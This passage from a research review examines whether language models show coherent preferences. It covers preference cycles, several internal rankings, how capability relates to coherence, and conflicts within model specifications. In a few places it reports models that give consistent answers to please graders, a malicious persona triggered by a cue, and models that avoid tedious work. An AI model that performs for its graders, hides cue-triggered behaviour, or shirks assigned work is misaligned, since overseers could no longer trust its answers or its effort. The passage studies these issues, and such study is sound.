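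This doesn't rule out the model used in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. Then A beats B almost every time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. The condition fails even though the averages give a single ranking. True cycles are harder to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

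Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them for each choice. This mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. The result would fit a model with several characters or sets of habits, but the same pattern appeared in questions of fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, Denver came third in two of the inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. The model's answers about population presumably don't reflect its preferences, so a mixture of rankings can come from confused knowledge as well as competing values. Chawla and colleagues also note that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture, and that nobody has independently validated the inferred rankings.

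### Whether more capable models are more consistent

The weighted-objective view would gain support if inconsistency disappeared as models improved. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. On question-answering tasks, more capable models had fewer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured one position regardless of which task was in it. On tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

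Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. The table shows how often the curves of three GPT-5.4 models never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models were much more coherent with reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. The mid-sized model was the most coherent both with and without reasoning.

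These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A more capable model can avoid cycles within one setting and still change its exchange rates between settings. Of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model the least. A capable model is presumably better at noticing what each setting requires, so greater capability could make its choices more orderly within each setting but less uniform across settings.

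### Conflicts between written principles

Developers often base training signals on a written specification of how a model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers rated how strongly the answers of 12 models favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and used the spread of the ratings to measure disagreement among the models.

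More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. Disagreement was also common among five OpenAI models that shared a published specification. Where these five disagreed most, judges found that all of them broke the specification in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Some of the conflicts came from the specification itself. Its instruction to assume good intentions, for example, can clash with its restrictions on risky information. Training based on such a document may not determine how much of one principle to give up for the other, so models can settle on different trade-offs.

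Zhang and colleagues also found that Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. This suggests that some broad priorities are stable, but the study compared different models rather than one model across settings. Averaging over thousands of requests can also hide changes from one request to the next in how much of one priority a model gives up for another.

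### What consistent choices would show

If a future model passed all these tests and used the same exchange rates in code, conversation and essays, it might have a single goal and choose actions to serve it, or it might be imitating text with a consistent point of view. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce several distinct sets of preferences, depending on whom it imitates, much like the models whose malicious persona appeared only with a cue.

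The consistency could also come from grading. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), developers increasingly train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. This training could teach a model to give matching answers because graders reward them. The method of instilling opposed beliefs about a grader could help check this. If a model became less consistent once it believed that its grader preferred varied answers, its consistency would be partly a way of pleasing the grader.

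Models can also have consistent preferences that don't match their training objective. The models that Wang and colleagues studied tended to avoid tedious work. When offered a short or a long version of a task, they chose the short one more often for tasks such as alphabetical sorting than for tasks such as writing metaphors, even when the answers would be equally long. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain it, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks.

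A goal should also guide what a model does when nobody asks it to choose between two options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models' measured preferences could be used to motivate better work, and Wang and colleagues report no reliable effect.
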